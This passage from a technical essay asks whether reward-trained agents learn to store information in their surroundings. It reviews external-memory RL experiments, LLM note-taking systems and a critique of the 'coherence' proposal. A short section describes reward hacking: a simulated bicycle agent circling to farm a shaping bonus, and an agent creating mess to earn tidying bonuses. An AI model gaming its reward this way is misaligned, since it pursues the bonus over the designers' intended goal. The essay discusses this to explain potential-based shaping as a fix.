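The difficulty is that very different motives can lead to the same choices. The table compares four imaginary people who all get 60.4% of the circles right from memory and 95.7% with reminders. It shows the reminder rate at which each is indifferent between using memory and using reminders, when full pay is 10 points per circle and when it is 100, with each point worth the same in both cases.

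| Person | Indifference point when full pay is 10 | Indifference point when full pay is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about pay and judges her memory correctly | 6.3 | 63 |
| Cares only about pay but expects to be right 50% of the time from memory | 5.2 | 52 |
| Dislikes relying on memory as much as losing 1 point per circle | 5.3 | 62 |
| Enjoys arranging circles as much as gaining 1 point per circle | 5.3 | 62 |

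At the lower rate of pay, it is almost impossible to tell apart someone who misjudges her memory, someone who avoids effort and someone with a drive to organise. Raising the pay identifies the first, because her mistake grows in proportion to the stakes, while a fixed dislike or enjoyment matters less. It can't distinguish the other two from each other. Sachdeva and Gilbert's result fits a mixture in which paying by points reduces the influence of effort or enjoyment but leaves the misjudgement in place.

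Experimenters could separate those two explanations by removing the need to remember. Suppose the computer lights up the correct edge whenever a coloured circle's turn comes, and participants know it will. Moving the circle in advance then saves no mental effort and doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake. People who set reminders to spare their memory should stop moving circles early, especially if each early move loses them a point. If they kept giving up points to arrange the circles, even after enough practice to unlearn old habits, neither saving effort nor misjudgement would explain it, and a separate drive would become a serious possibility.

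## Experiments on reward-trained agents that store information in their surroundings

Researchers can train an artificial agent on reward alone, which they can't do with a person. If the agent learns to leave marks for itself, an inborn liking for order can't be the reason. Such experiments therefore bear directly on the claim by Harutyunyan and colleagues that the standard model can't robustly teach an agent to organise its surroundings.

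### A bit that the agent can set

Some early experiments gave agents an external memory that they could change by acting. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, Mario Martín Muñoz trained such agents to stack blocks and search simulated scenes. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling took up the idea a year later in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. They admired his results but thought his algorithms assumed too much. The algorithms required each task to have a goal that some fixed policy could reach from every starting point within a set number of steps, and the agent did not try to find short routes.

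Peshkin and colleagues tried more general algorithms on simpler tasks. They added one bit to what the agent observed and gave it two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. The agent had no other memory. They compared this to putting a book by the door so that you remember to take it to work.

In one task, a cart drives along a row of five locations, from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It can't see whether it is loaded, so the locations in between look the same in both directions, and a cart without memory can't tell which way to go. If the cart can store one bit in its surroundings, it can drive right while the bit is set, clear it at the loading point, and drive left while it stays clear.

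Peshkin and colleagues used two algorithms that credit an action with all the reward that follows it in the run. They repeated the training 50 times, with 1,000 trials each. Most carts learned the shortest solution and kept to it, though a few found it and then lost it. Changing the bit took a step, so the carts had to learn an action that brought no reward of its own, as a robot does when it slides the cone.

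A harder version had a second loading point, where loading was punished. The algorithm sarsa(1) failed to settle on a good policy because it assigned each punishment equally to every action in the run. VAPS(1) assigned more of the punishment to unusual actions and consistently came close to the best policy. Both algorithms had the same reward and memory, so the difference in their results came from how they assigned credit.

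### Why a freely writable memory is hard to use

These results did not carry over easily to larger tasks. In 2016, a group led by Marvin Zhang gave agents a larger memory and concluded that reward provided too little information about how to use it, so the group trained the agents by imitation instead. This is close to what Harutyunyan and colleagues would expect.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in *The act of remembering*. In one task, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force turns 90% of its attempts to move up into moves down. A button turns the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither of the two standard algorithms they tried learned to use the bit consistently.

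The agent can write anything, including a false record. If it records "force off" before pressing the button, its observation becomes one that usually comes shortly before a cookie. An algorithm that passes value back from each observation to the one before it will give the false record credit for the cookie. A person would make the same mistake by ticking off every job on a list before starting, because days with a fully ticked list tend to end well.

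Toro Icarte and colleagues use a smaller task to show how this can undo a perfect policy. An agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to get a reward of 1. The environment looks the same throughout, but the agent can save its latest action to memory. The best policy is to do 1 and save it, do 2 and save it, then do 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the start.

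Now suppose the agent starts with action 2 and saves it. The order is already wrong, so the true value of this start is 0. But the memory now reads "2", and under the best policy a memory of "2" leads straight to action 3 and the reward, so the agent has learned to value it at 1. A one-step update therefore gives the wrong start a value of

$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

which is higher than 0.81. The agent abandons the best policy for one that earns nothing. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran Q-learning on this task, it kept jumping between the two.

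Crediting actions over more steps helps, because the missing reward is then attributed to the wrong start. In the cookie task, an algorithm that looked 20 steps ahead did far better than the same algorithm looking 5 steps ahead. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a memory in which agents could only choose whether to store their current observation, so they couldn't store anything that hadn't happened. With room for six observations, these agents solved a set of hallway tasks in which the same algorithm with an LSTM, a standard kind of internal memory, did no better than chance.

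Clark and Chalmers say that Otto automatically trusts his notebook, and the same habit causes problems for the agent. They add a debatable condition, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. This condition is useful in practice here because it rules out entries that he would like to be true but never checked.

Both remedies leave the agent's reward unchanged, but they require the designer to improve the learning rule or the external memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that learning may still end in an inferior policy, even when the memory has enough room for the best one.

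### Keeping time by moving

In these experiments the designer supplied the memory and the actions for writing to it. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) report an agent that made a memory out of something the designer had not supplied for that purpose.

Deverett and colleagues trained agents that look at a simulated screen and act only by moving their gaze. A red cue flashes, and a yellow cue follows 0.17 to 1.67 seconds later. The agent must then wait for the same interval before looking at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough. The researchers compared a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, with a feedforward network, which responds only to the current image.

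The feedforward agent's waits matched the intervals well, even though nothing inside it could keep time. It learned more slowly than the recurrent agent and was less accurate, tending to wait too long after short intervals and not long enough after long ones.

The agent measured the interval by moving its gaze. After the red flash, it began to look along a fixed route across the screen. When the yellow flash came, it switched to another route, which brought its gaze to the target after roughly the right delay. It could tell how much time had passed from where it was looking, much as you could time an egg by walking down a familiar street and noticing which shop you had reached. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biologists' term for insects coordinating their work through the traces they leave. They also mention a study in which rats learned to time an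 interval by performing a fixed sequence of movements that lasted about that long.

The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the starting point while it measured the interval. Activity in its network rose until the yellow flash, then fell back to its initial level over the same amount of time.

This comparison is close to the test needed for premise 3, since it gives the same task and reward to an agent that can remember and one that can't. Only the agent without memory used its movements to keep time, as Harutyunyan and colleagues would predict. By moving its gaze, the agent changed what it would see next, and what it saw carried information about the past. This isn't quite arranging its surroundings, since nothing on the screen changed. Nobody had designed the route its gaze took or rewarded the agent for following one.

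The feedforward agent learned the route well only when it was trained on long enough segments of experience. Deverett and colleagues normally used segments of 100 steps. When they shortened the reinforcement learning algorithm's segments to 10 steps, less than nearly all of the intervals, the feedforward agent did much worse. The recurrent agent did not, because the training of its internal memory still covered 100 steps. An agent that stores information outside itself relies entirely on credit assignment to connect the act of writing with the later reward, as the calculation with the chalk marks also suggested.

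### What an artifact is

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, published in April 2026, Martin, Mince, Saleh and Pajak tried to define external memory mathematically and then measure it. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. For example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded corner, she can be sure she once saw that page unfolded.

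The definition covers much more than notes and bookmarks. In the corridor, the robot always sees a plain wall just before it sees the dock, so the view of the dock is an artifact of the plain wall. Nobody put the dock there as a reminder, and the robot has no use for the information. The definition also excludes many real notes. If Alice's brother sometimes folds pages in her books, a folded corner is still a good clue but no longer a guarantee. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would allow for uncertainty.

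Their main theorem is that artifacts make part of the history redundant. Take a history $H$ that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. Delete the earlier observation to get a shorter history $H'$. Then

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. In words, the shorter history predicts what comes next just as well as the full one. The deleted observation could help only if the rest of the history left it in doubt, and the artifact removes that doubt. (The proof assumes that the artifact also fixes when the earlier observation occurred.) Each artifact that guarantees a different observation allows one more deletion.

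This result makes precise the fairly obvious idea that an agent needn't remember what it can read from its surroundings. It concerns the length of a record, not the size of a network, so it doesn't imply that an agent with artifacts could manage with fewer weights. Martin and colleagues tested that possibility experimentally.

### Finding the way with and without a path

The agents had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black dots, and an agent could see at most the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other step. After reaching the goal, it returned to the start.

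Martin and colleagues gave the simplest agents between 16 and 576 weights for each action, and trained 30 agents of each size from different random starting weights. They compared a blank grid with grids that had something drawn on them. In their terms, an agent externalises memory if it does at least as well with the drawing as a larger agent does without it. The table shows how often, on average, these agents reached the goal.

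| On the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
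| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, agents with 16 weights reached the goal more than three times as often as agents with 64 weights on a blank grid, and did about as well as agents with 400 weights.

Agents with 256 weights and a random path did significantly better than agents with 400 weights and no path, and so did agents with 256 weights and landmarks such as circles and triangles. The agents were therefore doing more than following lines, since a random path would have been useless if that were all they did. Any distinctive mark can help an agent tell where it is, and it can then learn which way to go from there.

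It is less clear whether this amounts to memory. Martin and colleagues limited the number of weights by cropping the view, so an agent with 16 weights saw only the 16 pixels at the centre of its cell. About a tenth of the pixels were black, so a patch of that size had about an 18% chance ($0.9^{16}$) of being blank. Roughly 31 of the 169 cells would therefore have looked identical to the smallest agents, and a path could help them as the cone helps the corridor robot. But the largest agents saw the full view, which was different in every cell, so they needed no information about the past. The shortest path still raised their total from 7,784 to 9,514, presumably by making a good policy easier to represent.

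Deep networks provide a cleaner comparison because networks of every size saw the full view. They also benefited, but generally less. For a network with three layers of 16 units each, the shortest path raised the total from 3,658 to 4,313. No smaller deep network with the misleading path did significantly better than a larger one on a blank grid.

### The agent's own trail

The fading trail is the most relevant case for Otto because the agent produces it. The agent leaves a noisy line behind it as it moves, and random pixels of the line disappear at each step. With the settings Martin and colleagues used, a pixel has about an even chance of lasting 100 steps.

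Agents with 256 weights and a trail reached the goal 7,599 times on average, significantly more than agents with 400 weights and no trail. The evidence for externalised memory was weaker at 400 weights and was not significant.

The result at 256 weights is also less impressive than it sounds, because agents with 400 weights happened to do slightly worse on a blank grid than agents with 256, which made them fairly easy to beat. For agents with 256 weights, the total was 757 higher with the trail than on a blank grid, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. For agents with 400 weights, it was 1,205 higher, or about 3.2 standard errors. So the trail probably does help, but the experiment doesn't establish how much capacity it saves.

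The agents could not avoid leaving a trail, because every step drew a line. They learned to read these marks. They could in principle also have learned to make them deliberately, for example by taking a detour to leave a more useful trail, but Martin and colleagues did not test for this and leave it to future work.

The chalk example suggested that a robot could learn to read marks before it has to make them. To test this, one could train agents on grids with a ready-made path, then remove the path and give the agents an action that draws a line but uses up one step. If they learned to draw more readily than agents that had never seen a path, that would show that learning to read marks can help an agent learn to make them.

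### When reward teaches an agent to remember

Whether an agent learns to use a memory also depends on what earns the reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) varied this systematically in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents used internal memory, so the results apply to notes only by analogy, but an agent that writes notes must also learn what is worth keeping.

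In the hardest task, an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. It has 128 steps and earns a reward of 1 for getting across. With this reward alone, five kinds of network with memory succeeded between 14% and 20% of the time, and one without memory succeeded 6% of the time.

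Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a reward of 0.1 each time the agent made progress along the path, and the best network now succeeded 75% of the time. When they instead gave a small reward just as often for revisiting familiar cells, success fell to between 2% and 7% for the networks with memory. Frequent reward therefore helps only if the agent has to remember the right things to earn it.

They express the distinction using reward machines, small automata that track whatever a reward depends on. On the invisible path, a machine with a single working state can give out the basic reward, because that reward depends only on the agent's arrival and not on the path. In another of their tasks, the agent sees an object near the start and must later turn towards the matching object at a junction. The machine for this task must also record the first object, because it determines which turn to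 reward.

By this test, the corridor resembles the invisible path. A machine can reward docking without information about which end the robot saw last, although the robot needs that information. The chalk robot's task resembles the junction, because the reward depends on which light was on. In the corridor, the reward depends only on docking, but it still favours memory because a robot that remembers will dock sooner.

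Even a reward that depends on the right memory may not be enough for an agent to learn a task. Malegaonkar and colleagues narrowed the agent's view in the junction task, so that it had to look for the object first. Three of the five networks with memory then did no better than chance. With a bonus for seeing new things, they succeeded between 91% and 98% of the time.

A small penalty had the largest effect. On the invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 from the reward for every step off the path. An agent that stays on the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy is unchanged. But an agent has to make mistakes to find the path. Success fell to zero for every network, and agents typically spent all 128 steps in known safe cells. The chalk robot has the same problem when each mark carries a penalty.

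The novelty bonus got the agents out of it, and the two best networks succeeded 55% to 59% of the time despite the penalty. One version of the bonus worked even though it added only about a third as much per step as the penalty subtracted. Harutyunyan and colleagues could reasonably cite this as a case where agents learned what they needed only after their designers added something to the task reward. But the designers added curiosity, not a preference for a good fit with one's surroundings. The bonus also helped only where the reward fell short. When the agents already earned a reward for progress along the path, the same kind of bonus often made them worse, and the success rate of one network fell from 75% to 61%.

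### Language models that take notes

Language models read and write text, so a designer can let them keep notes by saving something they write and showing it to them later. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve such notes.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about very long documents. A program shows the model about 5,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), together with the question and the model's notes so far. The model then writes new notes, up to 1,024 tokens long, which replace the old ones. After the last piece of the document, the model answers from its notes alone.

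The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody scores the notes. For each question, the model makes several attempts, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for attempt $i$ by subtracting the average reward of all $G$ attempts:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_k$$

It then applies this number to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including every version of the notes. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Training makes all the notes in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Training makes even a good note less likely if the attempt later fails, so the model needs many attempts to learn which notes help. But the update to each note uses the attempt's result directly rather than estimates of how valuable the later notes are. This avoids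 the mistake that made Q-learning fail in the task with three actions.

On documents of about 7,000 tokens, the trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 80% using its notes, while the original model scored 75% reading the whole document at once. At 896,000 tokens, the trained model scored 76% and the original 2%. Yu and colleagues trained the model on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take around 12 rounds of notes, but it still scored 71% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rounds.

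Much of this gap comes from having notes at all. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the trained model with an untrained model that follows the same procedure. Yu and colleagues report that the untrained note-taker did better than the original models on long documents, but its performance still fell substantially as documents grew. On a set of shorter, denser texts, the procedure helped an untrained model only slightly and sometimes made it worse. The trained models improved in both cases, so reward taught them to take better notes.

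They also checked whether the trained models lost early information as they rewrote their notes. They put half the key facts at the beginning of a document and half at the end, with distracting material in between. The models did about as well as when the facts were scattered at random.

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent that searches for information. At each turn, the agent writes a passage in which it summarises what it knows and works out what to do next, then sends a search query or gives an answer. A program deletes the older material, so the agent loses anything it leaves out of its summary unless it searches again. The reward depends only on the task, for example on whether the answers exactly match the correct ones, and includes nothing for good summaries or for saving memory.

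Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on tasks that combined two questions, then tested it on tasks that combined up to 16. On the longest tasks, it performed 3.5 times as well as an instruction-trained model twice its size, while using 3.7 times less memory. The researchers emphasise that the agent learned to manage its memory without any reward for doing so efficiently. The agent did learn what to keep this way, but much of the saving comes from the program's deletions, which the agent did not control.

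### What the models already knew

Before these models were trained to take notes, they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including summaries, minutes, shopping lists and advice on how to study. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the note-taking model already handled long documents better than a model without notes, even before it was trained to take them, so the models started with some of the skill.

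In the chalk example, such a model would start with a high value of $q$, the extent to which its choices depend on its marks. Its notes help from the start, so reward only has to improve them, as with Hanna and Corrado's thought actions. The models therefore can't show that reward would produce note-taking in an agent that had never encountered note-taking before.

This confound could even hide a separate drive. Suppose people have a basic urge to put things in order, and so write more lists than they need. Models trained on text that includes those lists might pick up habits that come from that urge, and a researcher who looked only at the final stage of training would attribute the habits entirely to reward.

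A partial remedy would be to require the models to write in an arbitrary set of symbols with no established meanings, which would make their experience with human notes less useful. One could then see whether reward taught them to use the symbols consistently. They would still have learned from human notes that writing things down is useful, but they would have to develop the code themselves, as the chalk robot does when it settles on what a mark means.

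The models also could not choose whether to take notes. In both systems, the program required a new set of notes at every step and removed nearly everything else. Reward influenced what the models wrote, whereas Otto also decided to carry a notebook. An experiment could study that decision by letting a model either keep the full text or replace it with notes, and varying how much each option reduces its reward.

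### Learning to leave marks and wanting to

The cart and the timing agent learned from reward alone, without any text, to store information outside themselves and use it. This refutes the claim that reward can't teach such habits. The claim that it can't do so *robustly* depends on what the standard model includes. If it includes one-step updates and a memory that accepts any entry, Harutyunyan and colleagues are right, since that combination failed even on a task with three actions. If it means only that the agent learns from reward, then it also includes better credit assignment and the claim is much weaker, though penalties for exploring can still make a good algorithm fail.

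These experiments don't show why a trained agent leaves marks. In all of them, useful marks led to more reward. An agent that wanted only reward would have learned to make them, and so would an agent that came to like making them because training had strengthened whatever led to success. Whether trained networks seek reward at all is a separate question that can't be answered from their scores.

The recurrent timing agent had the same reward as the feedforward agent and could have moved its gaze in the same way, but it kept its gaze still while it measured the interval. Training it on reward therefore didn't create a general habit of using the screen to keep time. This is weak evidence that agents use their surroundings only when doing so increases their reward, but we can infer little from it about agents that start with a drive to store information there. A designer can build such a drive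 into a robot by adding a bonus for informative marks, and evolution may have done something similar to people. Carts can learn to use a bit without this drive, but that isn't evidence that people lack it.

The test suggested for people's reminders would be stricter. Researchers would take an agent that had learned to leave marks and show it the information it needs at the moment of choice, while each mark still used up a step. If the agent stopped leaving marks as training continued, reward was probably maintaining the habit. If the researchers stopped training before the change, the agent might go on making marks indefinitely, but so would any network with fixed weights that didn't respond to the new display. They would have to train the agent in many settings where marks were sometimes useful and sometimes not, so that it could learn the difference, and then see whether it still made marks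 where they only delayed the reward.

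## Coherence and other principles proposed alongside reward

A designer who gives an agent a separate drive to organise its surroundings has to specify the drive's aim. A bonus for informative chalk marks would suit the robot at the fork but not a cook. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a more general aim, coherence, and other researchers have proposed principles that predict some of the same behaviour.

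### What coherence is

Coherence is a drive towards a "resonant coupling" between an agent and its surroundings. When the surroundings don't make sense to the agent, it is under what Harutyunyan and colleagues call epistemic tension, like the resistance people feel when a new idea doesn't fit with what they already think. Coherence drives the agent to resolve this tension. Otto resolves some of it when he reads the address in his notebook, and so does a cook when her bench is in order. Coherence is specific to one agent at one time, so a kitchen that suits one cook may frustrate another.

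Harutyunyan and colleagues want to create a drive towards good organisation by changing what value is. They decline to take the more obvious approach of adding a bonus for good organisation to the agent's reward, because this would introduce "another tradeoff" in which the agent has to weigh tidying against cooking. The agent would also be tidying for the sake of reward, which is the explanation they reject.

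A trade-off is hard to avoid, though. Sliding the cone takes a step that the corridor robot could have used to move toward the dock, so any principle for choosing the robot's actions must specify when sliding the cone is worth that step.

### The formula

Their proposal uses complex numbers, which have the form $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. The real part is $a$ and the imaginary part is $b$. You can picture $a + bi$ as an arrow that goes $a$ units across and $b$ units up. The arrow has a size and an angle, also called its phase. To multiply two complex numbers, you multiply their sizes and add their angles. The conjugate of a complex number, marked with a star, has the same size and the opposite angle.

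Reinforcement learning programs often calculate the value of an action by multiplying features, which describe how the situation looks, by weights, which the agent learns. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the features $\phi$ as the outside world and the weights $w$ as the agent's side, and make both complex. For a single feature, the value becomes

$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\,[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i\sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)]$$

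where $|w|$ and $|\phi|$ are the sizes and $\theta_w$ and $\theta_\phi$ the angles. The real part is the value that the agent tries to maximise, and the imaginary part is unresolved tension. With a weight of size 2 and a feature of size 3, the results are:

| Angle between them | Real part (value) | Imaginary part (tension) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

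If the two start 60 degrees apart and the agent brings them into line, the value rises from 3 to 6, although neither size has changed. Harutyunyan and colleagues define coherence as this alignment. They think coherence solves the credit assignment problem for notes and tidy desks, because organising raises the value immediately, so the agent needn't wait for a distant reward.

### What the complex form adds

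Write the weight as $a + bi$ and the feature as $c + di$. Then

$$w^*\phi = (ac + bd) + i\,(ad - bc)$$

The real part is the dot product of the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, so an agent with $n$ complex features gets the same values as one with $2n$ real features. The imaginary part is ordinary arithmetic on the same four numbers. The complex form therefore doesn't enlarge the set of values an agent can represent.

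Multiplying by a complex number restricts how one pair of real numbers can be turned into another. A general linear rule has four adjustable parameters, while complex multiplication has two and can only rotate and scale. This restriction helps when angles or timing matter and the designer wants the agent to learn from less experience. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (2026) argues that complex inputs alone don't make complex arithmetic useful, since a real-valued network may be able to represent the same structure in suitable coordinates. An example that Harutyunyan and colleagues give in support of their own proposal illustrates this. A real-valued network that learned modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) came to represent numbers by phase.

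Reinforcement learning also used complex values before the 2026 proposal. Hamagami, Shibuya and Shimada (2006), in *Complex-Valued Reinforcement Learning*, used what they called the coherence of complex values. A later chapter by Shibuya and Hamagami, also titled *Complex-Valued Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to aliased states. Their agent keeps a complex reference value $I$ that reflects what it has just done, and prefers actions for which the real part of $Q(x, a)\,I^*$ is large, where $x$ is the current observation. Each update rotates the learned values by a fixed angle, 30 degrees in their maze, so the phase works rather like a clock hand. The agent can then choose different actions in two places that look the same, depending on the phase of $I$.

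In the maze, the agent could sense only the walls around it. Ordinary Q-learning began to get worse after about 30 attempts. The complex-valued version with one-step updates did worse than random wandering, which took 85 steps on average. When each update also adjusted the value of the previous action, the complex-valued version settled on a route of 12 steps. Phase was of little use until the agent also had better credit assignment. Phase served as a compact internal memory, and the agent was driven only by a reward of 100 at the goal.

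In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) gave modern agents a complex-valued memory and trained them on reward alone in seven tasks with hidden information. In one task, a rover with an unreliable sensor has to find good rocks on a grid. On the smaller of two grids, agents with the best complex memory earned about twice as much reward as agents with a standard one. The two kinds of memory worked about equally well in a long corridor where the agent had to remember a single cue.

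These agents chose actions with a network that treated the real and imaginary parts as separate real numbers. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues then tried a network that kept the phase all the way to the choice of action, and it performed about as well. The gains may come mostly from the way the memory's internal updates preserve the size of what it stores, which real-valued memories can also do. The researchers also gave the complex agents longer stretches of experience for each update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complex numbers.

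Phase can matter more directly if the reward depends on it. In an example from *Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent gives equal weight to two actions in an environment that accepts blends of actions. It submits either their sum or their difference, suitably scaled, and a phase $\phi$ sets how often it submits each. Although the two actions have equal weight, the expected reward is $\cos\phi$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. "Coherence" here has its quantum physics meaning, and the agent is still maximising reward.

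### Problems with the formula

Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that a fully coherent agent satisfies a stronger condition, conjugate symmetry, which they write as $w = \phi^*$. They say the product then reduces to $|w|^2$, and they interpret this as the boundary between agent and environment disappearing. But their formula takes the conjugate of $w$, so under this condition the product is $\phi^2$. For a feature of size 3 at 60 degrees, $\phi^2$ has size 9 and an angle of 120 degrees, so its real part is −4.5 and its imaginary part is 7.8. This is probably a slip, and changing the condition to $w = \phi$ repairs it, giving a real part of 9 and an imaginary part of 0. The stated condition would be right if the formula multiplied $w$ by $\phi$ without taking a conjugate, but then equal angles would no longer remove the imaginary part.

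An imaginary part of zero is also a poor sign of coherence. In the last row of the table, the tension is 0 even though weight and feature point in opposite directions. With several features, tensions can also cancel. For example, two pairs like the one in the second row, one at 60 degrees and the other at −60, have a total tension of 0 and a total value of 6, but the value would be 12 if they were aligned. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that standard coefficients can measure the degree of alignment across many features. Such a coefficient would avoid the cancellation.

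The problem is more serious for Harutyunyan and colleagues' hypothesis that coherence generalises the Markov property. They say an interaction is Markov when the imaginary part is zero, but ordinary agents use real features and real weights, so their imaginary parts are always zero. Suppose the corridor robot represents "plain wall" by the number 1 and gives it a weight of 0.5. The product is 0.5, with no tension, even though "plain wall" isn't a Markov state. They also claim that no weights can align with real-valued observations in a non-Markov setting, but on their formula any positive real weight does.

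They could reply that the agent must first translate its observations into complex-valued features. The robot might represent a plain wall by an angle of 0 degrees if it saw the window last and 180 degrees if it saw the plant last. If the weight for going right has an angle of 0, the value of going right is then correctly positive in cell 2 and negative in cell 4. But the robot can only assign these angles if it already remembers which end it saw last. The proposal needs a rule that makes the imaginary part track the agent's confusion, and the formula doesn't supply one.

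It is also unclear what keeps value accurate as a prediction of reward. If training fits the weights to the rewards the agent receives, and the true return is 3, then the real part should stay at 3 after alignment unless the agent now earns more, in which case the extra value comes from reward. If alignment raises the value to 6 while the return stays at 3, the agent overestimates its return. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that their new source of value disturbs the usual Bellman equation, and leave fixing this to future work.

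An agent that gained value from alignment could also get it easily by turning its weights towards whatever it sees, like someone who stops minding a messy desk instead of tidying it. Harutyunyan and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to adjust either its weights or its features, and the formula does not rank sliding the cone above getting used to the corridor as it is.

The paper contains no experiment and no algorithm, though a working algorithm might resolve these difficulties. Harutyunyan and colleagues say they aim to establish a new way of thinking, not to propose precise methods. The Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal scheduled their presentation for mid-August 2026, and no direct reply seems to have appeared by early October. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) also has a principle called coherence, but there it means a balance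 between the possibilities open to an agent and the demands of its situation. That framework appears to be independent of theirs.

### Making a mess in order to tidy it

Harutyunyan and colleagues want an agent that resolves as much tension as possible and treats the imaginary part as "fuel". Merely avoiding tension isn't enough for them, since an agent could do that by hiding from anything new. Taken literally, their goal would reward an agent for creating tension so that it could resolve it.

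Suppose a kitchen has a tension of 5.2 when messy and 0 when tidy, and the cook gets a bonus equal to any tension she removes. With a discount factor of 0.9, she earns 5.2 by tidying the kitchen once, but $5.2/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 27, by tidying it and messing it up again forever. Designers have run into this kind of loop in practice. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles because it got a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away.

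The remedy, as with the corridor robot's bonus, is to base the bonus on a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best. With $\Phi_t$ as the potential at time $t$, the discounted total of the bonuses is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) + \dots = -\Phi_0$$

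If the potentials stay within fixed limits, each one after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the starting potential remains, which the agent can't change.

This applies to coherence if the potential is minus the tension. Tidying the kitchen still earns 5.2, but messing it up now incurs a penalty of 4.68, which the next tidying, discounted by one step, exactly cancels. The loop therefore gains nothing, but tidying also has no advantage over leaving the kitchen messy. A cook who never tidies gets a bonus of $5.2 - 0.9 \times 5.2 = 0.52$ at every step, and with discounting these bonuses also add up to 5.2. The cancellation works even if the tension of a messy kitchen changes as the cook gets used to it, as long as each step's bonus uses the tension at the time.

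A potential-based bonus for coherence can help an agent learn to organise by giving it a signal before any reward arrives, but organising will be part of the best policy only if the reward already made it so. Any other form of bonus can give the agent a new objective, but it can also change the best policy for the worse. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses are the only ones guaranteed to avoid this when the designer doesn't know how the environment works.

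A defender of a separate drive may accept the second option. A real drive should sometimes change what an agent does, and people sometimes make puzzles for themselves just to solve them. But then coherence competes with reward, and a designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, which is the trade-off Harutyunyan and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that also describes agency without starting from reward. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, derive it from physical assumptions about an agent and its surroundings. They don't assume that the agent has a Markov state, and its actions may depend on its whole history $h$. The agent favours actions $a$ with a low expected free energy:

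$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[P(s|a,h)\,\|\,P(s|h)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(s|a,h)}\big[H[P(o|s,h)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $s$ stands for what happens in the outside world and $o$ for what the agent observes. Risk measures how far the distribution of events the agent predicts, $P(s|a,h)$, differs from the one it prefers, $P(s|h)$. The theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so an agent "prefers" whatever has a high probability under $P(s|h)$. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about $o$ given $s$.

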